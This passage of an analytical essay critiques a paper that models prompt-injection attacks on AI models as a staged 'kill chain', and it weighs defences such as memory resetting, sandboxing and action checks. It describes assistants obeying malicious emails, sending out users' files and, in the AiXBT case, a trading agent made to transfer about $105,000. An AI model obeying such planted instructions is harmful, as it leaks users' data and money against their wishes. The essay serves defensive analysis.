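Nassi and colleagues class the first, second and fourth measures as mitigation, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, and memory resetting as remediation, which limits the damage afterwards. They class none of the four as prevention, and they found that every preventive measure in their survey, at any stage, makes the application noticeably less useful.

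Most of the research has gone into stopping injections and jailbreaks, which complicates the advice to break a later step. According to the paper, attackers will probably get through those two stages. It lists three defences against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. It lists seven against actions on objective, including running an agent's commands in an isolated environment and checking each action against what the user asked for.

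Blocking a step stops an attack only if the attack needs that step. Hutchins and colleagues could claim that blocking any one stage was enough because the intruders they described had to complete all seven. No case in the promptware survey has more than five stages. About half have no persistence as the survey defines it, so clearing the assistant's memory would not have stopped them. For example, an assistant may send out a user's files in the first conversation. Blocking persistence is still worthwhile because it can reduce a year of leaks to a single leak, but a developer who can add only one control should probably restrict what the agent may send or spend.

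The order of the stages is also open to objection. The chain puts Persistence after Privilege Escalation, and the January paper calls a successful jailbreak the key to persistence. But in Morris II, AgentFlayer and the calendar attack, the malicious text was stored before the model read it. Lockheed Martin's analysts could infer an exploit from an installed program, but an investigator who relied on this chain's order in the same way might wrongly conclude from a stored email that a jailbreak had already happened.

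Nassi and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They accept that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. That answers the complaint about order reasonably well, but it also weakens the case for counting stages, because the count means little if their boundaries are loose.

A more basic objection is that comparing these attacks to malware draws attention to the attacker's text and away from the application's design. The Lawfare essay compares them to Stuxnet and NotPetya, two destructive pieces of malware. Finding and removing a malicious program is a large part of the repair, but an assistant that obeyed a malicious email will still obey the next one after the first is removed from the inbox.

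AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent that the January paper discusses, shows how the label can mislead. In 2025 an intruder got into the agent's dashboard and queued commands that made it transfer about $105,000 to the intruder's account. The agent was following commands from its own dashboard, as designed, though the paper describes them as injected instructions. The obvious fixes are to protect the dashboard better and limit transfers, and defences against jailbreaking would not have helped.

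The authors say that the harm an attack can do depends on an application's tools, the permissions behind those tools and whether a person must approve its actions. Several of the defences they review change the application itself, for example by giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task. Their chain is therefore compatible with fixing the design, if developers use it before release to decide whether an assistant needs a memory at all and who may write to it.
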